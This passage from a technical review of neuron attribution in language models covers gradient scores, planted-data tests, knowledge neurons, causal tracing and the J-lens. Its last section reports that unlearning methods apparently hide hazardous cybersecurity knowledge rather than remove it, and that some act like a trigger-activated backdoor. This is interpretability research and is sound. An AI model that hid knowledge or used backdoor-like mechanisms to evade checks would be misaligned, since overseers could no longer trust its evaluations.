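The largest and most recent comparison is from November 2026, when Shilov and colleagues repeated their search for groups of neurons, using eight different scores. For each score, they built groups of 2 to 128 neurons from the top five per layer on a million prompts, then applied the same necessity and sufficiency tests as before. Coverage is the share of 852,263 prompts on which at least one group passed.

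| Score | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 9.94% |
| Gradient times standardised activation | 9.04% |
| Gradient times activation, for the next word in the actual text | 8.88% |
| Gradient times activation, for the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
| Activation magnitude times output length | 2.74% |
| Activation magnitude | 2.72% |
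| Standardised activation | 2.53% |

Unless otherwise noted in the row, the gradient is of the log probability of the model's own top prediction. The shuffled groups contain neurons from the best-performing score's groups, but in the wrong combinations. So the method's best grouping of neurons selected by magnitude explained slightly fewer prompts than incorrectly grouped neurons selected by the best-performing score.

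The main problem with the three activation scores seems to be that none of them contains information about the model's prediction. Weighting by output length didn't add that information, and it raised coverage by only 0.02 percentage points. Neurons that are active everywhere may also have lowered magnitude's coverage, since they could fill the five places each score had per layer. This is probably a smaller problem, because standardising activations should push most of those neurons down the ranking, yet it gave the lowest coverage of all.

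Removing the activation from the best-performing score also reduced coverage, from 9.94 to 6.31 percent. This matches the Llama-7B results, where activation helped when combined with a measure of what the neuron promotes.

Very few of these prompts ask for facts. A passing group might supply a closing bracket or the second half of "each other". In the team's main run, an AI model sorted many of the groups by function. The retrieval and computation category, which includes copying and arithmetic as well as factual recall, accounted for only 2.9 percent of the prompts these groups explained. The comparison therefore shows which scores find neurons that matter to predictions in general, and the older experiments are still the more direct evidence about factual answers.

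### Information gain

Information gain, one of the scores that compare activations between two kinds of prompt, has also faced a removal test. To compute it, researchers sort a neuron's activations into bins:

$$\mathrm{Gain}_i = H(Y) - \sum_b P(b)\,H(Y \mid b).$$

Here $Y$ is the kind of prompt, $b$ is the bin and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If half the prompts ask for Ireland's capital and half are about physics, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. A neuron that is active on every Irish prompt and inactive on every physics prompt removes all of that uncertainty, so it scores 1. In the earlier example, B, C and D score 1 and A scores 0. A plain difference in activation, with physics as the reference, separates the neurons in the same way.

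*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (October 2026) compares information gain with the effect of removing neurons in five models. Each prompt contained a record with a website's name and IP address, and the model had to copy one of them. The researchers first found the attention heads responsible for the copying. They then ranked individual dimensions of those heads' outputs, which they call neurons, once by information gain and once by how much zeroing each one lowered the log probability of the correct answer.

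The two rankings put the same dimension first in only one of the five models. In three others, their top dimensions differed but were in the same head, and in the fifth they were in different heads. The ties in the Irish example suggest that the information-gain ranking's choice of top dimension may have been close to arbitrary. Its contrasting prompts were arithmetic questions with no record, which differ so much from the other prompts that many dimensions could separate the two sets almost perfectly.

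This is weaker evidence about MLP neurons than the study's wording suggests. Standard attention doesn't apply a nonlinear function to each output dimension, so a model can spread a signal over any mixture of a head's dimensions without changing its behaviour. Each MLP neuron has its own activation function, so there is more reason to treat it as a natural unit. The task also requires copying from the prompt rather than recalling a fact.

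A dimension can also affect the answer without separating prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the dimension with the largest effect on the answer was no better than a random dimension at detecting prompts that ask for network information. In the other models, the dimensions with the largest effect were good detectors on the original data, but when the researchers tested all five detectors on records from a different source, three did worse than chance.

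### When the score and the test measure the same thing

Comparisons that test neurons by removing them favor scores that estimate the effect of removal. Shilov and colleagues, for example, rank neurons by gradient times activation, which estimates the effect of setting an activation to zero, and then zero activations to see which groups pass. Activation magnitude doesn't estimate this effect, so it does worse in these comparisons partly because of how they test the neurons.

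How much this matters depends on the question. Removing neurons is the right way to test which ones affect the answer "Dublin", and the comparison is a useful check on whether an approximation that takes less compute is good enough. The approximation could have failed, as it does where the probability curve is flat. But doing well on this test isn't enough to show that a method has found where the model stores the fact, because removing neurons one at a time can miss those that have substitutes and can pick out neurons that merely keep the model working.

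Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, take the match between score and test as far as it can go. Their method, published in September 2026, learns a ranking by optimising the test directly. Every component starts with a score $S_i$ of zero. At each training step, the method draws a random number $k$ and gives each component a weight

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(S_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \alpha_i = k.$$

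The component then takes the value

$$\alpha_i\,a_i + (1-\alpha_i)\,a_i^{\text{ref}},$$

where $a_i$ is the value it computes while the model processes the original prompt and $a_i^{\text{ref}}$ is its value on a reference prompt. A weight of 1 leaves the component alone and a weight of 0 replaces its value entirely. Training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps preferring the original answer. Because $k$ varies from step to step, the top ten components have to work with little help, and so do the top thousand, which include those ten. The nesting gives the method its name, after Russian dolls that fit inside one another.

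The paper proves that, with plain gradient descent, the method's first update is on average a version of integrated gradients that gives extra weight to the middle of the path and subtracts the mean score. Later updates differ because the method then computes gradients while replacing low-ranked components more than high-ranked ones. It can therefore partly account for how components work together, which scores computed on the intact model can't do.

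Matryoshka attribution leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's public ranking for finding responsible components, scoring 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. The benchmark keeps the top $k$ components, replaces the rest with reference values and measures how much of the original logit gap remains, then combines the results over many values of $k$. The leading entry ranked connections between components rather than single neurons.

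A score above 1 means that the right answer has a larger lead with components replaced than in the intact model. In the example with two cities, all three neurons together give Dublin a lead of 0.5, while B alone gives it a lead of 2, four times as large. A ranking can therefore score higher by placing opponents like C at the bottom. Identifying opponents is useful, but rewarding it means that the benchmark doesn't simply measure how accurately a ranking reproduces the model's behaviour.

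Two further experiments in the paper show how closely the result depends on the test. In one, Arora, Acharya and colleagues trained the ranking for the opposite task, in which replacing the top components should switch the model to the other answer. The new ranking did worse on the standard measure and better on the reversed one, which they call unsurprising. In the other, they used zeros as the replacement values. Matryoshka attribution still did well, but gradient methods that had been strong with reference values lost much of their advantage. Anyone claiming that one score is best should therefore specify the intervention used to test it.

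### Data planted in chosen weights

One way around the problem is to choose where a model stores something and then check whether a score can find it. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, did this with four older models. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The models' training data was from before then, so it didn't include these sentences.

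For each sentence, the team took a fresh copy of the model, chose a new random sample of a small share of the output vectors across all layers, and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested how well a scoring method could identify the neurons whose output vectors they had trained. In the harder version, they trained the output vectors of 0.1 percent of the neurons and used the scoring method to list the same number of neurons. The table gives the percentage of trained neurons that appeared on the list.

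| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT2-XL (1.5B) | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, pushed towards 0 or 1 | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Learned mask | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Removing each neuron in turn | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | not reported |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activation magnitude times output length | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
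| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every method did far better than chance. But integrated gradients and removal gave nearly the same results in the three models where the team tested both. In the two larger models, each missed more than 80 percent of the planted neurons. We would expect this if the circularity objection is right. Integrated gradients may estimate the effect of removal very well and still miss the same neurons that removal misses.

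The training procedure may explain why removal missed so many neurons. In GPT2-XL, 0.1 percent of the neurons is about 300, and they all help with one sentence, so each may contribute little. The team also trained until the average loss fell below 0.05, which means a typical probability above 95 percent for each correct token. At that level the probability curve is nearly flat, so removing one neuron may hardly change the output.

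The learned masks judge neurons together. Each neuron's activation is multiplied by an adjustable number $m_i$, and training looks for numbers that minimise

$$\ell(m) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|,$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the sentence and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping neurons. If two neurons can replace each other, the mask can drop one but then has to keep the other. The stronger version pushes each number towards 0 or 1, so that training resembles the final choice between keeping and removing a neuron. Both versions require training for every sentence, which makes them much less convenient than a score from one backward pass.

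Activation magnitude did better here than in the removal tests, and the planted data doesn't support a general rule that integrated gradients beats it. Magnitude was far behind integrated gradients in the smallest model, at 11.1 percent against 53.5, but ahead in both Pythia models. When the team planted each sentence in 1 percent of the neurons and let each method select that many, integrated gradients was ahead in all four models, although its lead in Pythia-2.8B was only 11.6 to 7.8 percent.

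The test may also favour magnitude in one respect. During training, the gradient for an output vector is proportional to the neuron's activation:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_i} = a_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o},$$

where $o$ is the output of the MLP layer. Plain gradient descent would therefore change the vectors of active neurons most. If it also made them longer, multiplying activation by length would help to pick them out from neighbours whose vectors never changed. The same formula implies that a planted neuron with an activation near zero would hardly change at all. It would still count as a target, so even a perfect method might score below 100 percent.

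Chang and colleagues also ran a removal test on passages that the models had memorised during ordinary training. They report that the two tests rank the five methods in the same order overall, with the near-binary mask first, although the order doesn't hold in every column of the table. This agreement makes it less likely that removal tests simply favour methods that share their assumptions. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 0.5 percent of neurons that the mask chose made the model forget 57.7 percent of the target passage's tokens on average.

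### Recovering neurons and weights from earlier work

Planted data is artificial, so another option is to look for neurons that a different method has already linked to a task. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out addition, including in questions about hours, months and weekdays. They learned which directions in the model's internal vectors controlled the answer, then chose neurons whose output vectors lined up with those directions. Shilov and colleagues ranked the same layer's 14,336 neurons by gradient times activation, averaged over 256 prompts per task, and counted how many of the 28 neurons were in the top 40.

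| Task | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 76.9% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81.3% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

A random list of 40 neurons would contain, on average, less than 0.1 known neurons. So the score identified neurons that a very different procedure had also selected. But between half and two thirds of each list were other neurons, which may be false positives or neurons that the first search missed. The reference list also came from experiments that changed the model's internal vectors, so it isn't completely independent of interventions. Shilov and colleagues didn't report the same test for activation magnitude, so this result supports the gradient score but doesn't show how much better it is than magnitude.

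Arora, Acharya and colleagues used the same neurons to test Matryoshka attribution. With suitable training settings, it found at least as many of them as integrated gradients did. With one setting of the optimiser Adam, it did no better than chance, because that setting makes the first updates depend only on the sign of each gradient. The other mask-learning methods also performed at chance. Learned masks were the best methods on the planted data, so these results suggest that their success depends heavily on the task and the training details.

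The same paper includes a toy network in which the experimenters know the true rule. The network has to learn which of 128 inputs affect which of 128 outputs, but all the information must pass through only 16 numbers, which creates many spurious connections alongside the real ones. Gradient-based rankings and Matryoshka attribution identified the real connections much better than rankings based on the size of a connection or on how often its input and output are active together. This supports the case against magnitude without relying on a removal test, but the result is for connections in a tiny network, not neurons in a language model.

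A form of integrated gradients that samples random points along the path was best at recovering the true connections. When the researchers instead kept only the top-ranked connections and measured the network's loss, Matryoshka attribution, which had been trained for that test, did best.

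## Whether highly ranked neurons hold the fact

The better scores find neurons that affect an answer. Calling them "knowledge neurons" makes the stronger claim that the model stores the fact in those neurons.

### Knowledge neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested this claim by applying Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. In "Carl cures those horses", "those" must be plural because "horses" is, which is a rule of grammar and not a fact about the world. The team took 283 pairs of a noun and a determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those"), put each pair into 1,000 sentences and scored BERT's neurons for their effect on the determiner. They used the same integrated gradients method and thresholds as Dai and colleagues.

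The search found neurons just as it does for facts. One neuron in layer 9 passed the filter for every pair with "these" or "those", and one in layer 10 passed for most pairs with "this" or "that". Neither passed for pairs of the opposite grammatical number. The team left out a third neuron, in layer 11, that passed for about 90 percent of the singular pairs, because it also scored very highly on a few pairs with "these".

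As with facts, the final threshold for recurrence across prompts indicates how stable the rankings are. Niu and colleagues report average thresholds of 62 to 78 percent for six kinds of determiner agreement and 52 to 81 percent for six ParaRel relations. The grammar and fact lists are therefore about equally stable, and both consist mostly of neurons in the top layers.

Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of every plural modifier the team tested, including "two", "both" and "several", which the search hadn't used. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". People mostly use "scattered" with plural nouns, so the team concludes that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

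These shifts rarely changed which determiner BERT gave a higher probability. The table shows the share of sentences in which that was the grammatical determiner, before and after the team suppressed the selected neurons.

| Type of sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Regular noun | 100% | 94.8% |
| Irregular noun | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| Regular noun with an adjective | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| Irregular noun with an adjective | 97.4% | 95.4% |

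For facts, Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues, who used two collections of factual prompts to measure how often editing the knowledge neurons made a model give a chosen new answer.

| Collection | T5-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| CounterFact | 47.9% | 1.7% |

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, and that the rest of the model determines the final output.

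### The ranking and the word "knowledge"

The experiment on determiners is evidence against the name "knowledge neuron" but, if anything, supports the ranking. The search finds neurons for "those" as readily as for "Dublin", so finding a neuron isn't by itself evidence that it holds knowledge. But suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, even words that weren't used to select it, which is what we would expect from a good ranking.

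The small number of changed choices is evidence against one or two neurons deciding the answer, but it doesn't show that the search ranked the wrong neurons first. A fall of 29 percent, the average that Dai and colleagues measured for facts, would lower the probability of "Dublin" from 0.80 to 0.57, which would still leave it in first place. Even the most important neuron in a model can have a small effect if thousands of others contribute too. To show that the ranking is wrong, researchers would need to find an equally small set of other neurons whose removal changes more choices.

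The failed edits are harder to assess because the search may have picked the wrong neurons, or the edit may have changed the right ones ineffectively. Success on CounterFact ranged from 2 to 48 percent depending on the model, which is enough to rule out knowledge neurons as a dependable editing tool. In Chang and colleagues' tests with planted sentences, integrated gradients missed most of the planted neurons in the larger models, which suggests that the search is at least part of the problem.

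The argument from "scattered" depends on what "knowledge" means. A language model learns that Dublin is Ireland's capital from texts in which those words occur together, so relying on co-occurrence doesn't distinguish patterns from knowledge. A more useful standard is whether changing the fact also changes the model's answer when the question is asked in another form.

Niu and colleagues applied that standard to ROME, an editing method from 2022 that rewrites part of one MLP layer. After they edited GPT-2 XL to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". They also replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. The edits worked on the original prompts in at least 96 percent of cases, but much less often on reversed questions and synonyms.

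ROME doesn't use neuron scores, so these failures aren't direct evidence about rankings. They may not even show that ROME edited the wrong place. Models often answer paraphrases of a question differently, as Elazar and colleagues found with BERT-large. If a model has learned "toothache" and "tooth pain" as partly separate associations, editing one won't change the other. The model may then have no single item that corresponds to the fact, and a search for the neurons that hold it will find neurons for one wording of the question.

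Questions with several steps raise a similar problem. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also no longer give Dublin as the city where he studied. Editing methods in the 2023 evaluation scored about 50 percent on consequences like this and about 90 percent on paraphrases.

One possible reason is that the model has learned a shortcut from Humphrey to Dublin that bypasses the university. The edit would leave that shortcut intact. Ranking neurons on the question about the city would find the shortcut's neurons, and suppressing the neurons for Trinity College would not change the answer. Models do sometimes use the intermediate step, as Arora and colleagues showed with the neurons for Texas. A researcher therefore needs to know whether the model uses that step before treating an unchanged answer as evidence that the neurons don't matter.

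### Causal tracing and the success of edits

Many researchers check a claim about where a fact is by changing the model there and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this check works. Their method for locating facts was causal tracing, which measures where in the model information about the answer is present. It has three steps:

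1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal vectors. In their example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the original vectors at one token in a few neighbouring layers, and see how far the probability recovers.

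The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

If restoring the MLP outputs around layer 6 brings "Seattle" back to 0.46, the effect there is about 0.5.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. ROME was set to edit layer 6 of this model because tracing effects, averaged over many facts, were high around there. But for many individual facts, the effects peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The team used ROME to give each fact a false answer, editing one of nine layers at a time. They scored each edit by how far it moved the probability of the false answer towards 1.

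If editing works best where the fact is stored, edits should succeed more often at layers with large tracing effects. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 in layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent, and the two together explained 94.8 percent.

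These numbers need careful interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and most of what the choice of layer explained was probably the difference between the last layer and the rest. The team repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing the true answer or strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer then explained only 58.5 percent of the variation. This left much more for tracing to explain, but adding the tracing effect still explained at most another 3.2 percent.

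ROME has a high success rate, but if an edit can install a new answer at almost any layer, success at one layer is poor evidence that that layer stored the old answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override what other layers have contributed, since every layer adds to the same residual stream.

The same reasoning applies to a single neuron. A hypothetical neuron E has an activation of 1 on the Irish prompt and adds nothing to the logit of any city. The logit of "Dublin" is 5 higher than that of "Cork". Rewriting E's output vector so that it adds 10 to the logit of "Cork" makes the model answer "Cork", although E had no part in the original answer. A similar edit to almost any active neuron would have the same effect.

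Zeroing is a better test in this respect, because setting a neuron that supports "Dublin" to zero lowers the probability of "Dublin", while setting E to zero before the edit doesn't change it. Amplification falls between editing and zeroing, since it uses the neuron's existing output vector but can make that vector override everything else. Entity cells are still the strongest case for single neurons, because activating the wrong cell didn't restore the right answer.

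Hase and colleagues include the original work on knowledge neurons in their criticism. They point out that getting an effect by changing the suggested location doesn't show that the size of the effect is proportional to the strength of the evidence for that location, or that changing other locations wouldn't have worked as well. A neuron ranking can meet the first objection if higher scores predict larger effects across many facts, and the second if changing equally large sets of low-ranked neurons has much smaller effects. The removal tests with random neurons partly make this comparison.

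Hase and colleagues studied whole layers in models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they haven't shown that neuron scores fail to guide editing. They also don't think their result discredits causal tracing, which in their view shows where information about a fact passes through the model, not where a change would be most effective.

### Recall in attention layers

Even a perfect ranking of MLP neurons would be incomplete if attention layers also help recall the fact. In GPT models, causal tracing mostly points to MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models from four families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, using 100 facts that each model knew. GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring the output of early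 attention layers recovered much of the answer's probability.

In a second test, which gave a different result, the team restored the original vectors at the subject but kept either the attention layers or the MLP layers fixed at their noisy values, choosing the layers where the tracing effect was most concentrated. If the restoration then helps less, the fixed layers were passing on the restored information.

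| Model | Loss of the restoration effect, attention held back | Loss of the restoration effect, MLP held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, MLP layers matter far more than attention in all four models, including the two that had seemed different. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates the importance of attention because information can take another route when one attention layer is held back. They therefore ran a third test, setting the output of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero at the last token of the subject. Early attention layers again mattered in the Qwen models.

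The third test takes the 50 tokens the model ranks highest at the subject and counts how many resemble words that often appear with that subject on Wikipedia. For Ireland, "whiskey" might count as well as "Dublin". The test doesn't measure whether the model answers a question correctly. A lower count means that the model has lost some of its associations with the subject, which could happen without any damage to the place that stores a particular fact.

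Attention may matter here because it combines the tokens of the name. At "Needle", the model can't identify the subject as a building in Seattle until attention has brought in "Space" from the previous token. If so, restoring or blocking early attention would have a large effect on recall even if MLP neurons supplied the fact afterwards. This would also fit the entity cells in the early MLP layers of Qwen2.5-7B, which would respond to the whole name after attention had combined its parts.

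The difference between model families is also less clear than the four main models suggest. In the wider set, tracing pointed to both attention and MLP layers in the Qwen models. Early attention contributed in GPT-2 Large and, in the third test, in Llama-3.2-3B. These results don't identify individual neurons, but they do mean that a correct list of MLP neurons can still leave out components the model needs to answer.

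### Reading neurons with the J-lens

In the most recent defence of neurons, published in November 2026 for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap start from what neurons contribute rather than what activates them. They interpret neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced this technique to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words at some point in its processing.

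A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how each number in the final layer's vector responds to a small change in each number of the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The J-lens averages these tables over many tokens of ordinary text to get one matrix per layer, $J_\ell$. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by this matrix and then by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

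$$r_i = W_U\, J_\ell\, v_i.$$

Vocabulary projection is the special case of the J-lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity, as if no layers came after the neuron. A gradient score includes the later layers' response, but only for one prompt. The J-lens averages that response across prompts, so it gives each neuron a fixed reading that includes its typical indirect effects through later layers.

If neuron D activates B in most contexts, the J-lens should show "Dublin" even if D's projection shows only "whiskey" and "rugby". But if D activates B only in questions about capitals, and these make up 1 percent of the text used for averaging, the J-lens will show only about 1 percent of the effect.

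The average can also be noisy. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, the J-lens weights all token positions equally, even though some have very noisy gradients that corrupt the result. Their improved J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding the groups that give poor readings. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens. A strange reading from the J-lens could therefore come from a fault in the lens, and doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron has no clear function.

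Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

One example is a neuron that promotes "John" on both a prompt about a password cracker and a prompt about a Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't include "John". The neuron's inputs look like a confusing mixture, but its output is the same name both times. This supports interpreting neurons by their outputs, but it also shows why a neuron with a readable output need not hold a fact. An attribution method could correctly rank this neuron highly for both questions, yet the neuron contains nothing about passwords or the Bible that the model could use to determine when "John" is the right answer, so "token expression"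 is a fair description of its role here.

Tigges and colleagues reach a similar view of neurons by a different method, tracing what activates each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and which later components use its output. They report that most neurons have a single function or one that far outweighs the others. Given a written description of a neuron, an AI judge could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is lenient for the present purpose, because a description such as "Ireland" would separate passages about Dublin from random text very well without showing whether the neuron has anything to do with capitals.

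### A fact spread over several neurons

Shone and Dunlap also traced how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, as one would expect from the redundancy that Shilov and colleagues measured. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that models recall facts through several paths at once, and that these paths can still be interpreted.

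Suppose, for example, that "Cork", "Dublin" and "London" are the only candidates and start with equal logits. One neuron responds to Ireland and promotes Irish cities. Another responds to questions about capitals and promotes capital cities.

| Neuron | Added to Cork's logit | Added to Dublin's logit | Added to London's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capitals | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both together | 2 | 4 | 2 |

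With both neurons active, "Dublin" has a probability of 0.79. Removing the Ireland neuron leaves "Dublin" and "London" tied at 0.47, and removing the capitals neuron leaves "Dublin" tied with "Cork". A good attribution score ranks both neurons highly, removing either one lowers the probability of "Dublin", and both have interpretable output vectors, but neither contains the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital. The model answers correctly because "Dublin" is the only candidate that both neurons promote.

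Editing this fact through either neuron would have side effects. Making the Ireland neuron promote "Cork" more strongly than "Dublin" would change the model's answer about the capital, but it would also make Cork a more likely answer to questions about Ireland's largest city or the home of its parliament. A real model uses far more neurons, and some may be more specific than these two. But this arrangement would explain why suppressing a few knowledge neurons has a modest effect, why the lists for different capitals overlap, and why the neurons are still easy to interpret.

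The traces are weaker evidence for this picture if neurons often look related to the fact by chance. A prompt about Ireland activates many neurons that represent Irish concepts, whether or not they affect the answer. The highly ranked neurons should therefore be compared with neurons that are equally active on the same prompt but don't affect the answer when changed. If both groups represent Irish concepts equally often, the highly ranked neurons' connection to Ireland reflects the prompt's topic, not how the model recalls the fact.

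### Hiding a fact and removing it

A model may still hold a fact even if changing a group of neurons makes it answer wrongly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They compared each retrained model's neurons with those of the original to see how the training had lowered its accuracy. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The methods whose effects generalised seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears in the text.

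Those methods retrain a model's weights, while a test of knowledge neurons usually just sets a few activations to zero, so the test is even less likely to erase anything. If the model stops answering "Dublin" when a neuron is off, the neuron may have contained the link to Ireland, but it may equally have passed on information from other parts of the model or helped it produce city names. Asking the same model, with the neuron still off, which country has Dublin as its capital or where the Irish parliament sits would help distinguish these cases. If it still answers correctly, the neuron was needed for the original prompt, but the model kept enough of what it knows about Dublin elsewhere.
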